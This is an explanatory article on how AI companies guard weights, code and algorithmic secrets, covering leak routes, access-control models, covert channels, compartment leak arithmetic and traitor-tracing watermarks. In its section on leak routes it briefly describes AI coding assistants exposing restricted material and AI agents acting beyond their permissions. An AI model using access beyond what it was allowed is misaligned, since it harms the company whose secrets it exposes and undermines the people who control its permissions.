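# Internal information controls at AI companies: watermarking, classification, clearances and data-flow monitoring

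## What AI companies try to keep secret, and the four kinds of control

Internal information controls are the rules and tools an organisation uses to limit which of its staff can see a piece of information, govern how they handle it, and try to detect leaks. Governments have long used such controls to protect military secrets, and trading firms have their own versions. AI companies adopted them late because, for most of the field's history, researchers published their findings. In the early 2020s, the leading developers began to withhold many of their advances, which gave them secrets to protect. Their controls fall into four kinds: individually marked copies that can be used to identify a leaker, classification labels, clearances that determine who gets access, and software that monitors the movement of data.

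### Weights, code and ideas

An AI company has three things worth stealing: model weights, source code and algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Source code is the software that prepares the data, runs the training and serves the model to customers. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a way of filtering training data or a change to a network's structure that lets it learn faster.

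*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, gives the fullest treatment of algorithmic secrets. It calls them "algorithmic insights" and sorts them by the stage at which they apply. Some improve the main training run, and others improve the model after that run. An example of the second kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more useful. A third kind makes a finished model cheaper to run or improves its answers. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already public.

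Code overlaps with algorithmic secrets, since much of what a company knows is in its code. It is still a separate category because code is stored in files, which software can label, mark and inspect as they leave the company. But people can pass on the ideas in the code without the files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe that exists as code, in an internal document and in its developers' heads. An attacker may be able to get the recipe by copying the code, stealing the document or getting a developer to talk.

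American trade secret law covers both methods and code. A patent attorney explains in National Law Review's *AI May Be the Missing Link to Your Company's Trade Secret Theft* that a trade secret must draw economic value from not being generally known, and its owner must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A company that had no controls may therefore have no claim to bring after a leak.

### Why a short idea is harder to guard than a huge file

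According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, six properties affect how exposed a secret is and how much a thief would want it: its size, how many people need access to it, the medium that holds it, whether outsiders can observe it, how well it transfers to other systems, and how long it stays valuable.

Weights and ideas differ most in size. A one-terabyte weight file takes about 22 hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits a second, and about three months if the company caps outgoing traffic at one megabit a second. A page of pseudocode takes a fraction of a second to send under the same cap, and a person who has memorised it can take it out without using a connection.

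Methods are also harder to contain than weights, because engineers have to read, discuss and apply them. A company can keep weights on servers and off every laptop, as RAND recommended in 2024 for all but the lowest of its five security levels. But a method ends up on laptops, in chat channels, in slides for management, and in the memory of everyone who worked on it.

Some secrets are also visible from outside, where internal controls cannot protect them. Anyone who used a "reasoning model" could see that it worked through a problem at length before answering, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no trace in the product. A secret's transferability and shelf life affect the value of stealing it more than the difficulty. A trick that works on any model attracts more thieves than one tied to particular hardware. Some advantages last for years, while others disappear within weeks because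 a rival independently finds the same thing.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between how valuable a secret is and how much information it contains. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Participants in their workshop thought the mechanism could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

Even short secrets can sometimes be kept. In Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed to quantitative trading firms. People there told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could eliminate their firm's advantage, yet the firms keep that advantage. He also claimed that thousands of people across the AI companies had access to the most important secrets, while perhaps only dozens at any one company needed the details of a given breakthrough.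 These are one insider's impressions, from an essay urging much tighter security at AI companies. But if the gap is anywhere near that large, companies could cut access substantially without hindering the work.

### What a stolen method is worth

A thief can run or adapt stolen weights immediately, without doing any research. A stolen method gives the thief nothing to run, but it can improve every model the thief trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that some methods are in certain respects worth more than any single model, provided that the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use them. A criminal gang without those resources could do little with even the world's best training method except sell it. Stolen weights also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

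This is hard to quantify. The usual measure is how quickly the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls each year. RAND's report relies on the best-known figure, which is that the computing power needed by language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a gain of roughly three times a year. That figure is now historical and was always imprecise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the underlying estimate as 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a gain of 1.8 to 6.3 times a year.

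Work on more recent models has widened the range. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of the prominent estimates, 16 to 60 times a year for models of 2023 to 2025. It measures how fast the models that use the least compute reach a level that others have already reached, and it includes improvements made after the main training run. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6 times a year with data and model size held fixed. Tadepalli pools four estimates, giving half the weight to the falling cost of running models, and gets a central rate of about 2.5 times a year.

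Anson Ho, who worked on several of these estimates, reviewed them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. Including error bars, they ranged from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own best guess was 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he warned that it might change from day to day. Data are scarce because companies seldom disclose how much computing power a model took. In one of his own models, Ho also assumed that all companies have equally good methods at any given time, which is untrue when they succeed in keeping secrets from one another.

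These rates are also a poor guide to the value of a single secret, because a few ideas may account for most of the progress. In experiments that retrained older designs, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to the move from an older kind of network to the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and quantity of training data. Researchers published both ideas openly. The result depends on extrapolating from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude, so it may not hold up. Ho thinks that better data explains much of the progress too. But if the finding is even roughly right, the typical internal trick is worth very little, and companies will find it hard to decide in advance which ideas to protect.

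Aschenbrenner's claim that guarded secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power looks more plausible against this background, but it depends on a years-long lead that rivals don't close through their own research. At the rate of progress he assumed, about 3.2 times a year, a tenfold advantage takes two years to build up and a hundredfold advantage takes four, not counting some extra gains he expected.

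### How secrets get out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack techniques, from phishing to military takeover. Thirty-eight come from RAND's earlier work on model weights, and five of the six new ones depend on someone talking, watching or listening. Grouped by who or what carries the secret out, the techniques fall into six main routes.

Outside attackers break in through unpatched software, stolen passwords or wrongly configured systems. The experts RAND consulted judged that even an amateur with a budget of $1,000 could feasibly exploit exposed credentials and misconfigurations. Skilled attackers can also buy an unknown software flaw for between $10,000 and $2.5 million.

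Insiders who deliberately steal or leak information already have access to it. A foreign intelligence service may have bribed or blackmailed some of them, or sent them to apply for jobs at the company. Others act out of a grievance or for money.

Careless staff leak secrets accidentally at conferences, at parties, or while using a laptop on a train. The RAND participants ranked human intelligence, the gathering of secrets through people, as their top concern, and considered such loose talk a major part of it. This is the judgement of twenty experts, and nobody has a count of such leaks.

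Departing staff lawfully take knowledge with them, and some also take files. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports Apple's allegation that at least 11 more former employees kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI. *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (Schliep, 2026) reports that AI companies are turning to lawsuits against competitors and former employees. However, a stolen method is hard to distinguish from an engineer's ordinary skill.

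Vendors hold company information or supply equipment and software that run inside the company. Open-source packages belong in the same category because most AI development depends on them, and an attacker who corrupts one reaches everyone who installs it.

AI tools are the newest way for secrets to leak. An internal coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show engineers material from projects they aren't allowed to see. Public chatbots also raise a legal problem. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* describes how, in January 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a trade-secret claim because the plaintiff had developed her ideas in a public AI tool, whose provider owed her no duty of confidence. She had no lawyer, the ruling does not bind other courts, and it did not address business accounts with confidentiality terms. Still, one employee who enters secrets into a personal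 account could weaken a company's claim. AI agents, which carry out tasks with their own permissions, add to the risk, and Nealon's *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue* advises companies to examine what those permissions allow.

### The four controls

Individually marked copies carry a different watermark for each recipient. The mark may be an invisible pattern in a document, slightly altered spacing, or a harmless variation in a piece of code. If a copy leaks, the company reads the mark and looks up who received it. A canary trap varies the content instead, giving each person a slightly different version of the facts so that a leaked version points to its source.

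Classification labels show how sensitive a file is and which handling rules apply, such as a ban on printing it or sending it outside the company. A label can be a line at the top of a page that people are supposed to follow, or a machine-readable tag that the file system enforces.

A clearance is a decision, made after vetting, that a person may be trusted with information up to a stated level. Clearances are usually combined with need-to-know and compartments. Need-to-know is the rule that even a cleared person sees only what their current task requires. Compartments are closed sets of information, each with its own list of authorised people. Under these rules, a researcher who works on training data would have no access to the network design team's notes, even with the highest clearance.

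Data-flow monitoring covers several kinds of software. Data loss prevention (DLP) inspects what leaves a device or network and blocks or reports whatever breaks the rules. Behaviour analytics learns each user's normal activity and raises an alert when it changes, for example when someone who usually opens ten files a day opens a thousand. Taint tracking tags sensitive data so that every copy or derived file carries the same restrictions. An egress limit caps or blocks outgoing traffic regardless of its content. RAND's report includes all four kinds of control in its scale of five security levels, most of them from the middle level up.

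### Preventing, detecting, tracing and deterring

A control can prevent a leak, detect one during or soon after it happens, trace it to a person, or deter people from trying. People who argue about whether these controls work often have different purposes in mind. Prevention lowers the chance of a leak, while detection mostly limits the damage. A company that learns within an hour that a file was copied may still recover the laptop, but one that learns a year later can do little except sue. Tracing comes too late to protect the leaked secret, but it can stop the same person from leaking another.

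| Control | Prevent | Detect | Trace | Deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked copies | No | Only once a copy surfaces | Yes, their main use | Yes, if staff know of them |
| Classification labels | Only if people or software enforce them | Indirectly, by telling monitoring software what to look for | Hardly | A little: nobody can plead ignorance |
| Clearances and need-to-know | Yes, their main use | No | They shorten the list of suspects | Somewhat |
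| Data-flow monitoring | When it blocks and does not merely report | Yes, its main use | Yes, through its logs | Yes, if staff know of it |

Labels do almost nothing alone, but the other controls depend on them. DLP software that cannot distinguish a secret design document from one that isn't sensitive will either block both or let both through.

A watermark can deter an engineer with a career and a house in California, who has a lot to lose if a copied file is traced to her. An intelligence officer abroad who copies the same file through her hacked account loses nothing, and the watermark will identify the engineer as the source.

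Most of these controls do not stop someone from describing a method in conversation. A conversation has no watermark or label and does not cross a network that software could inspect. Clearances and need-to-know rules still help because they limit how many people know the method.

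## What theory says about labels, access lists and compartments

A classification label restricts access only if a computer checks it before opening the file. Computer scientists have studied such checks since the early 1970s, at first mostly for military systems, and have proved theorems about several of them. The theorems concern programs that move data between files, and are little help against an engineer who needs a secret for her job and decides to sell it. For that case, simple arithmetic about how many people know each secret is more useful.

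### One request under four systems

In an invented case, an engineer who tests finished models wants to open a file containing the company's recipe for filtering training data. The file is labeled "Secret, training data". A colleague has asked her to check one number in it.

With a plain access list, a file's owner decides who may open it. Security engineers call this discretionary access control. If the owner adds a colleague to the list, the system lets her open the file and doesn't check its label. If she makes a copy, she owns the copy and can share it with anyone.

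Under role-based access control, users inherit the permissions attached to their role, as the security vendor Cyberhaven explains. If the "research engineer" role includes access to the research folder, every research engineer can read it without asking anyone. A company could define narrower roles, but with 20 projects and five kinds of job it might need 100 of them, and somebody would have to keep them up to date.

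Attribute-based access control tests each request against rules about the person, the file, the operation and sometimes the circumstances, according to *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, from the American standards agency NIST (Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014). A rule might let people read the recipe only if they work on training data, hold a Secret clearance and are using a company laptop. The engineer works on evaluation, so the system refuses her. But if the personnel database still listed her on a training-data project she left last year, she would get in.

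Under mandatory access control, a central authority sets the rules and the file's owner can't override them. According to *Secure Architecture Principles*, lecture slides from the South Korean university KAIST, the difference is that the information belongs to the authority and not to individual users. Role and attribute rules can be mandatory too, if only the security team can edit them. The colleague would then have to ask that team for an exception, or look up the number and tell her.

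The systems described so far only control whether she can open the file. If she can, she or a program running under her account could still paste the recipe into a document that the whole company can read.

### No reading up, no writing down

The best-known attempt to close that gap began with *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), a report for the American research organisation MITRE. In its model, every file has a classification and every user has a clearance. Each is a label made up of a level, such as Internal or Secret, and a set of compartments. One label "dominates" another if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's.

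The recipe's label is (Secret, {training data}). The engineer's clearance is (Secret, {evaluation}), which does not dominate the label, so she can't read the recipe even though her level is high enough. Her manager, whose clearance is (Secret, {training data, evaluation}), can read it.

McLean, in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, gives a compact statement of the rules as they stood in 1976:

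- No reading up: a user may read a file only if her clearance dominates its label.
- No writing down: each session runs at a current level, which may be lower than the user's clearance. A program may read only files whose labels the current level dominates, and may add only to files whose labels dominate the current level. To both read and change a file, the session must be at exactly the file's level.
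- An access list must also permit the access.

The rule against writing to a lower level mainly defends against malicious software. Suppose a researcher on the training-data team installs a plug-in containing hidden code. The plug-in runs with her permissions, so it can open the recipe. If an access list were the only control, it could also copy the recipe to a public folder. Under Bell and LaPadula's rules, a session that can read the recipe can't write to that folder. This makes her work more awkward, because she must switch to a lower-level session to write to all staff, and she can't open the recipe from there.

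The model's Basic Security Theorem is that if a system starts in a secure state, and no step adds a forbidden access or leaves one in place, then every later state is secure. McLean showed in 1985 that this establishes little. He replaced the rule against writing to a lower classification level with roughly its reverse, which lets a program copy secrets into public files, and proved the same theorem for the altered model. The proof works by induction from one state to the next, so it would work for almost any definition of "secure".

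Two years later, *Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) described a worse case, called System Z. When anyone requests a file, System Z lowers every user and every file to the lowest level and grants the request. Each state it reaches satisfies Bell and LaPadula's definition, yet everyone can read everything. An obvious repair is a "tranquility" rule, which forbids changing the label of a file in use. But McLean pointed out that the published model contained no such rule, that one of its own worked examples broke it, and that a system that never allowed such changes would be too restrictive to use.

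Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, replied that McLean had misunderstood what a model is for. In engineering, he argued, a model is an abstraction that helps people think about a problem. That defence is reasonable, but it doesn't answer System Z. In practice, whoever can change labels controls the whole scheme. If an administrator relabels a folder "Internal" because a deadline is near, the folder loses its stricter protection, as everything does in System Z.

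### Labels that follow the data

Bell and LaPadula attached their rules to users and files. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, followed the information itself as programs copy and combine it. She wrote A → B if information in class A may flow into class B, and A ⊕ B for the class of anything computed from both. If a program computes a value from inputs of classes A₁ to Aₙ and stores it in a file of class B, the step is secure only if

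A₁ ⊕ A₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B.

A report that combines the filtering recipe with evaluation scores must carry both compartments, and only people in both may read it. Denning showed that security classes form a lattice, in which any two classes have a single lowest class that information from both can flow into. The assumptions are modest: there are finitely many classes, none is redundant, and if information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow directly from A to C. With 20 compartments, there are just over a million possible combinations, although a company would use only a few of them.

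With a lattice, any sequence of secure operations is also secure, so a checker only has to examine each operation separately. Denning proposed building the check into the compiler, the software that turns source code into a runnable program, so that it could reject a leaky program before it ran. She noticed that if the checks happened during the run instead, a program could break the rules on purpose and send a message through the record of blocked operations.

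Denning's method also catches leaks in which a program copies no secret data. For example, a training script might write "done" to a public log only if a secret setting is above a threshold. Anyone who reads the log can then tell whether the setting is above the threshold by checking whether "done" appears. Denning called this an implicit flow. To prevent the leak, the log must be in a class that is allowed to receive information about the setting.

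This guarantees that programs won't move information to a place where its class isn't allowed. The guarantee requires correct labels at the start, a list of every operation that moves information, and hardware and programming languages that work as specified. It does not cover what Denning called covert channels, such as a program's effect on how busy the computer is.

A drawback of strict tracking is that labels tend to rise. Several early systems never lowered a label, so anything that touched a secret stayed secret even after someone had replaced its contents. A rising label can also reveal information, for instance when a user can no longer see a file they could open the day before. The analysis also overestimates leaks, and Millen recalls in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that models of this type found some that didn't exist. Modern taint tracking uses the same idea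 and most likely produces false alarms too.

Denning's most useful distinction for an AI company may be between the right to access information and the right to pass it on. An access list grants access but leaves readers to decide whether to pass the information on. Flow control restricts both, but it applies only to programs.

### Rules that depend on what someone has already seen

An AI company might also want to stop any one person from assembling an entire training method. A model from finance comes close to this. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), Brewer and Nash formalised the rule that a market analyst who has seen one oil company's private plans may not advise its competitor.

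"The Chinese Wall Security Policy" groups files into company datasets, and groups the datasets of competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. A new analyst may open any file. Once she has opened Oil Company A's files, she can't open Oil Company B's, but she can still open those of any one bank. Because access depends on what each person has already opened, the system has to keep a complete record of it.

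An AI company could create one conflict class containing its data recipe, its network design and its methods for improving a model after the main training run. An engineer could work on any one of the three, and the system would then block her access to the other two.

Brewer and Nash proved that nobody can open more than one dataset in a class, and that a class with k datasets needs at least k people for every dataset to have a possible reader. In practice it may need more. In their example, five analysts cover five car makers and all happen to choose Oil Company A, which leaves nobody to read Oil Company B's files.

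They also argued that Bell and LaPadula's model cannot express this policy. Their example is a manager who wants one analyst to cover for another who is off sick. He can't tell from a table of clearances whether the stand-in has already read a competitor's files. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, replied that a lattice can enforce the policy. For a company choosing software, the dispute matters less than the need for a record of past access.

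The model's rule for writing is the hardest to work under. An analyst could read Oil Company A's plans and copy them into a bank's file, where a colleague who advises Oil Company B would find them. To prevent this, Brewer and Nash barred anyone who can read raw information in one dataset from writing to another. An analyst who has opened two datasets therefore can't write to either. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, judged this very restrictive and proposed letting the conflicts change as information moves, which adds walls but permits more writing. Within days, the original rule would block engineers who have to combine parts of a training system.

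The model also counts only what a person has opened on the computer. If the data team explains its recipe to the network designers in a meeting, the record still shows that the designers have never seen it.

### Covert channels

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. Even if the customer blocks files and messages, the program could encode a few bits in the bill for its services. It could open and close a file that the owner's other program also tries to open, so that "busy" means one and "free" means zero. It could also use more computing power at some moments than at others, so that the owner could read the data from changes in the computer's speed.

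Lampson reserved the term "covert channel" for routes that nobody designed to carry information, such as the load on the machine. Later writers also applied it to the file trick. Millen learned of covert channels just after proving that an experimental operating-system kernel at MITRE satisfied Bell and LaPadula's rules. The kernel's designer told him that a high-level program could signal to a lower-level one by using up the disk quota, since the lower-level program could detect that the disk was full. The proof was correct but didn't rule out this channel, because the rules covered files and the disk quota wasn't a file.

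Engineers can narrow these channels by adding random delays or making the computer's clock less precise. Lecture notes from Purdue University summarise Steven Lipner's 1975 view that closing storage channels has few drawbacks, whereas closing covert channels, in Lampson's sense, slows a system unreasonably. Official standards therefore allowed slow leaks. The US Defense Department's "Orange Book" required class B2 systems to avoid storage channels faster than one bit a second and to be able to record the use of any faster than one bit every ten seconds.

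Such limits protect weights far better than ideas. At one bit a second, a terabyte of weights would take about 250,000 years to leak, while a 2,000-character page of pseudocode would take about four and a half hours. Even at a tenth of a bit a second, slow enough to be exempt from the recording requirement, the page would leak in less than two days.

Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, thought this tolerance was a mistake. They calculated that even a noisy channel, which sends one bit about every 17 minutes and gets a quarter of them wrong, can deliver a yes-or-no answer with 99% confidence in about five hours. One design they discussed gives each level its own hardware with no electronic connection to the others. This removes covert channels, but people must carry data between the machines by hand, which introduces mistakes. They preferred a distributed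 system that shares only specially built disks and network units. Millen reports that nobody built their version, probably because potential sponsors had accepted that it couldn't be done.

Millen recalls a workshop at which Bob Morris was asked whether anyone had tried to exploit covert channels maliciously. Morris answered "Yes", but Millen gives no details. Covert channels are hard to exploit because the attacker has to plant a program near the secret and usually needs a second program to receive the signal. Proctor and Neumann observe that a malicious user with the right clearance can simply read the data instead. She can then photograph the screen or remember what she saw. An AI company that has not yet restricted ordinary access would therefore gain little from trying to close covert channels such as disk quotas.

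### The approved summary

Compartments can't be completely sealed if the teams are building one product. The training-data team has to tell the evaluation team something about what it changed, usually in a summary that a manager has approved. Security theorists call such a deliberate release "declassification".

Noninterference, the strictest definition of security, requires that what people at a lower level can observe stays the same whatever happens at the higher level. Giving them a summary of the recipe violates this, because a different recipe would have produced a different summary. In Denning's model, the summary carries the same class as the recipe, so the people who need the summary can't read it.

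The models allow the summary only as an exception. Bell and LaPadula exempt "trusted subjects" from the rule against writing down. Brewer and Nash let everyone read "sanitised" information, which has been stripped of any sign of which company it came from, and they assume that such sanitising is possible. Their writing rule would forbid anyone who can read the raw data from putting a sanitised version in the shared dataset, so someone has to do that outside the rules, and the theorem then depends on that person's judgement.

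Sabelfeld and Sands (2007), in *Declassification*, surveyed attempts to control such exceptions. They sorted the approaches by what a system releases, who releases it, and where and when the release happens. They worried mainly that an attacker could misuse the release mechanism to extract more than anyone intended.

A series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret even if each answer seems harmless. Suppose the evaluation team may ask whether a secret setting is above a given value, and a manager considers each answer harmless. With twenty well-chosen questions, the team can identify one setting out of about a million. The approval process has to consider what the same people have already received, because reviewing each answer separately would miss this.

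Slides by Sabelfeld (2009) add the principle that an approved release must not mask other leaks. For example, a summary might give only the approved percentage improvement, while an attached chart shows the date the team changed its method. Software can check that the summary went to the right people after the right person approved it, but can't determine whether an expert could reconstruct the method from it.

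### How much smaller groups help

None of these models controls what people say, so it matters how many people know each secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation as the central principle for protecting algorithmic secrets, because it reduces how many devices hold a secret and how many people have complete knowledge.

Suppose each person who knows a secret leaks it with probability p in a given year, independently of everyone else. All n of them keep quiet with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is

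P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. This figure is invented. If 1,000 people know the secret, the probability that it leaks within a year is 63%. If 50 people know it, the probability is 4.9% within one year and 22% within five. If rivals will discover the secret in six months anyway, only the risk during those six months matters, which is about 2.5% for 50 people.

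Now suppose the company has 1,000 staff and 20 secrets. It can tell everyone everything, or divide the staff into 20 compartments of 50 people, each holding one secret. The chance that at least one secret leaks in a year is 63% either way, because all 1,000 people still know something they could leak. But if a leaker gives away everything she knows, the open company loses an average of 12.6 secrets a year, while the divided company loses about one and has a 1.5% chance of losing four or more.

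The benefit of compartments depends heavily on that condition about the leaker. If she passes on a single secret at random, the open company also loses only about one a year, so compartments save nothing on average, although they still stop her from choosing the most valuable secret.

Real leaks are not independent. For example, staff may be more inclined to leak after layoffs. Suppose p is 0.02% in half the years and 0.18% in the other half, which keeps the average at 0.1%. The chance of a leak among 1,000 people falls from 63% to 51%, because the leaks cluster in bad years. Among 50 people it barely changes, at 4.8%. The formula therefore overstates the risk for large groups when people's willingness to leak rises and falls together, but it is nearly right for small ones.

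Shared computer systems are a bigger problem. If all 20 compartments keep their files on one server that an attacker has a 2% chance of breaking into each year, every secret has at least a 2% chance of being exposed each year, however small the compartments are.

Dependence between leaks matters most when a thief needs several pieces. If a recipe is divided into three parts, each known to a different group of 50 people, the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 8,600 that all three leak in the same year. But a spy who obtains one part will look for the others. The chance that at least one part leaks is about 14%. If the spy then has an even chance of getting each of the other two, her chance of getting all three is about 3.5%, roughly 300 times higher than the formula gives.

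The assumption of equal risk fails as well. Suppose ten of the 1,000 staff each have a 5.05% chance of leaking and the rest each have a 0.05% chance, which again averages 0.1%. A 50-person compartment with none of the ten has a 2.5% risk of a leak, while one that includes one of them has a 7.3% risk. This difference is a reason to vet people as well as limit their number. Small groups may also attract more attention, since a foreign intelligence service that knows which 50 people hold a secret can concentrate on them. If that raises each person's risk fivefold from 0.1%, the compartment's risk becomes 22%. Each person's risk would have to rise about twentyfold to cancel the entire benefit of reducing the group from 1,000 to 50.

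Some people must know several secrets because they fit the parts together, run the servers or decide what to fund. The table compares several arrangements using invented inputs. Each leaker gives away everything she knows, and each person's risk of leaking is 0.1% a year unless the row lists a different figure.

| Arrangement | Chance that a given secret leaks in a year | Average number lost, out of 20 | Chance of losing all 20 |
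|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 people know all 20 secrets | 63% | 12.6 | 63% |
| 20 compartments of 50 | 4.9% | 1.0 | Almost nil |
| Each person belongs to two compartments | 9.5% | 1.9 | Almost nil |
| 20 compartments of 50 on a shared server with a 2% risk of a break-in | 6.8% | 1.4 | 2% |
| 20 compartments of 50, plus ten more people who know everything | 5.8% | 1.2 | 1% |
| The same, but each of those ten has a 1% risk | 14% | 2.8 | 9.6% |

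Putting everyone in two compartments roughly doubles the average loss, but a total loss remains almost impossible. Ten people who know everything add little to the average if they are no more likely to leak than anyone else. But spies would most like to recruit these people, and hackers would most like to control their accounts. If each of them carries a 1% risk, the chance of losing everything is close to 10%. Reducing the group from ten to three would lower that chance to about 3%, while dividing the other 1,000 people into even smaller compartments would not change it.

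## Marked copies that identify a leaker, in theory and in tests

If a secret known to 50 people leaks, the access list gives the company 50 suspects. Individually marked copies can reduce that to one, but only if the company gets hold of the leaked copy and can still read the mark.

### Ways of marking a document

The crudest mark is the recipient's name in large grey letters across every page. It reminds people that the company can trace the copy, but a leaker can crop it out or cover it. Hidden marks are harder to remove because the leaker doesn't know where they are. Most hidden marks consist of small choices between two versions of a detail, which software reads as ones and zeros.

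Spacing can encode the bits that identify a copy. A slightly wide gap between two words means one, and a normal gap means zero. Zero-width characters, which are invisible on the screen, can also encode bits. They survive copying and pasting, but not printing or photographing. Software can also change the shape of a letter by a few pixels. Differences in wording, such as "large" in some copies and "big" in others, also survive retyping.

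*TRACE* (2026), a paper by researchers in Singapore and China on marking documents through letter shapes, reviews the alternatives. Marks made by adjusting the spacing hold little information and are easily destroyed, and some can be read only by someone who has the original. Changing the wording is generally unacceptable in contracts and confidential files, where the exact words matter.

A canary trap goes further and changes a fact. In an invented example, half the recipients of a training recipe read that the filter discards 31% of documents, and the other half read 32%. The difference survives retyping, and even conversation if the leaker repeats the number. But many recipients now have a false fact. The security team has to find details that look real but that nobody will use, which is difficult in a technical document meant to be used.

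Each two-way choice doubles the number of different copies. Ten choices give 1,024 copies and eleven give 2,048, so eleven are enough to tell 2,000 recipients apart.

Eleven choices are too few in practice, because 2,000 recipients use all but 48 of the possible patterns. If an unmarked draft leaks, the software will still find a pattern in it, and there is a 98% chance that the pattern belongs to some recipient. Misreading a single choice will also usually identify the wrong person. With 24 choices, the chance that an arbitrary pattern matches any recipient falls to about 1 in 8,400.

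### When two recipients compare copies

Two recipients who compare their copies side by side can see every place where the copies differ. With random patterns of eleven choices, the copies will differ in five or six places on average. If they differ in six, the recipients can choose either version at each place and make 64 different copies. Two of these are the originals, and about 60 of the other 62 match the copies of colleagues who had nothing to do with the leak. An attacker who has broken into two employees' accounts can do the same without either employee knowing.

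Colluders who compare their copies can't see marks where the copies agree, and collusion-resistant codes rely on this. The codes use patterns so long that any copy the colluders assemble still contains detectable traces of their own versions.

No code can rule out a wrong accusation. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla each have a marked copy, and someone leaks a copy that has, at each marked place, the version that at least two of the three share. Any two of them could have made this copy without the third, because at every place at least one of the two has the majority version. The company therefore can't be certain that any one of them is guilty. It can only keep the probability of a wrong accusation below some small number ε.

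Dan Boneh and James Shaw designed the first fairly practical code of this kind in the 1990s. According to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019), the code's length grows as c⁴ log n, where n is the number of recipients and c the number of colluders. In 2003 Gábor Tardos found a code whose length grows only as c² log n, and proved that no code's length can grow more slowly than the square of c. Doubling the number of colluders makes Tardos's code four times as long and Boneh and Shaw's sixteen times as long.

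Tardos's method is random. For each place in the document, the company secretly draws a probability p. It then gives each recipient version 1 with probability p and version 0 otherwise. When a copy leaks, the company goes through it place by place and updates a score for every recipient. If the version in the leaked copy had probability q of going to any given recipient, then at that place:

- a recipient who has the same version gains √((1 − q)/q) points;
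- a recipient who has the other version loses √(q/(1 − q)) points.

Sharing a rare version with the leaked copy therefore counts for much more than sharing a common one. An innocent recipient's expected change is q√((1 − q)/q) − (1 − q)√(q/(1 − q)), which is zero, so her score wanders around zero. The colluders' combined score climbs because every version in the leaked copy came from one of them. The company accuses anyone whose score passes a threshold. This scoring rule is a later refinement by Boris Škorić and others, as *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011) recounts. Tardos's original proof required a code of length

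ℓ = 100 c² ln(n/ε).

With 2,000 recipients, two colluders and a 1-in-1,000 chance of accusing anyone innocent, this comes to 100 × 4 × ln(2,000,000), or about 5,800 two-way choices. Three colluders would require about 13,000.

A tighter proof later replaced the constant 100 with 85, which reduces the number of choices to about 4,900. In *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues argued that a code about five times shorter than the original achieves typical error rates, which would be roughly 1,200 choices here. Part of that reduction comes from letting colluders escape more often, and part from assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013) gives a constant of about 5.35 for large groups of colluders. With two colluders, that constant would mean around 310 choices, but the result doesn't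 cover such small groups.

A company can use these codes only if its material has room for enough choices. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) found room for about 35 choices in Python files that averaged 42 lines, and about 200 in files that averaged 463 lines. At those densities, fitting 5,800 choices takes 7,000 to 13,000 lines of code, and fitting 1,200 takes about 1,400 to 2,800. A stolen codebase is easily long enough, but a page of pseudocode, which may contain the more valuable secret, is too short.

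### Documents: photographs, retyping and rewording

*TRACE* encodes a bit in a letter by moving the end of one stroke slightly closer to a reference point on the same letter for a zero, or further from it for a one. The method relies on the letter's skeleton staying roughly in place when blurring changes the pixels around a stroke. It assumes the leaker takes a screenshot, or prints the document and then scans or photographs the printout.

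The researchers marked text in three Latin and two Chinese fonts at six sizes. In 12-point text in the Latin fonts, they read 92.5% to 97.5% of the choices correctly from screenshots and 90% to 96.7% from photographs of printouts. An earlier method got only 66% to 72% right from photographs, when guessing would get half right. Accuracy was somewhat lower for the Chinese fonts, at 86% to 90% from photographs. In a separate test, the researchers assumed that a leaker knew the method but not its settings and distorted the letters to spoil the mark, and they still read at least 96.5% of the choices correctly.

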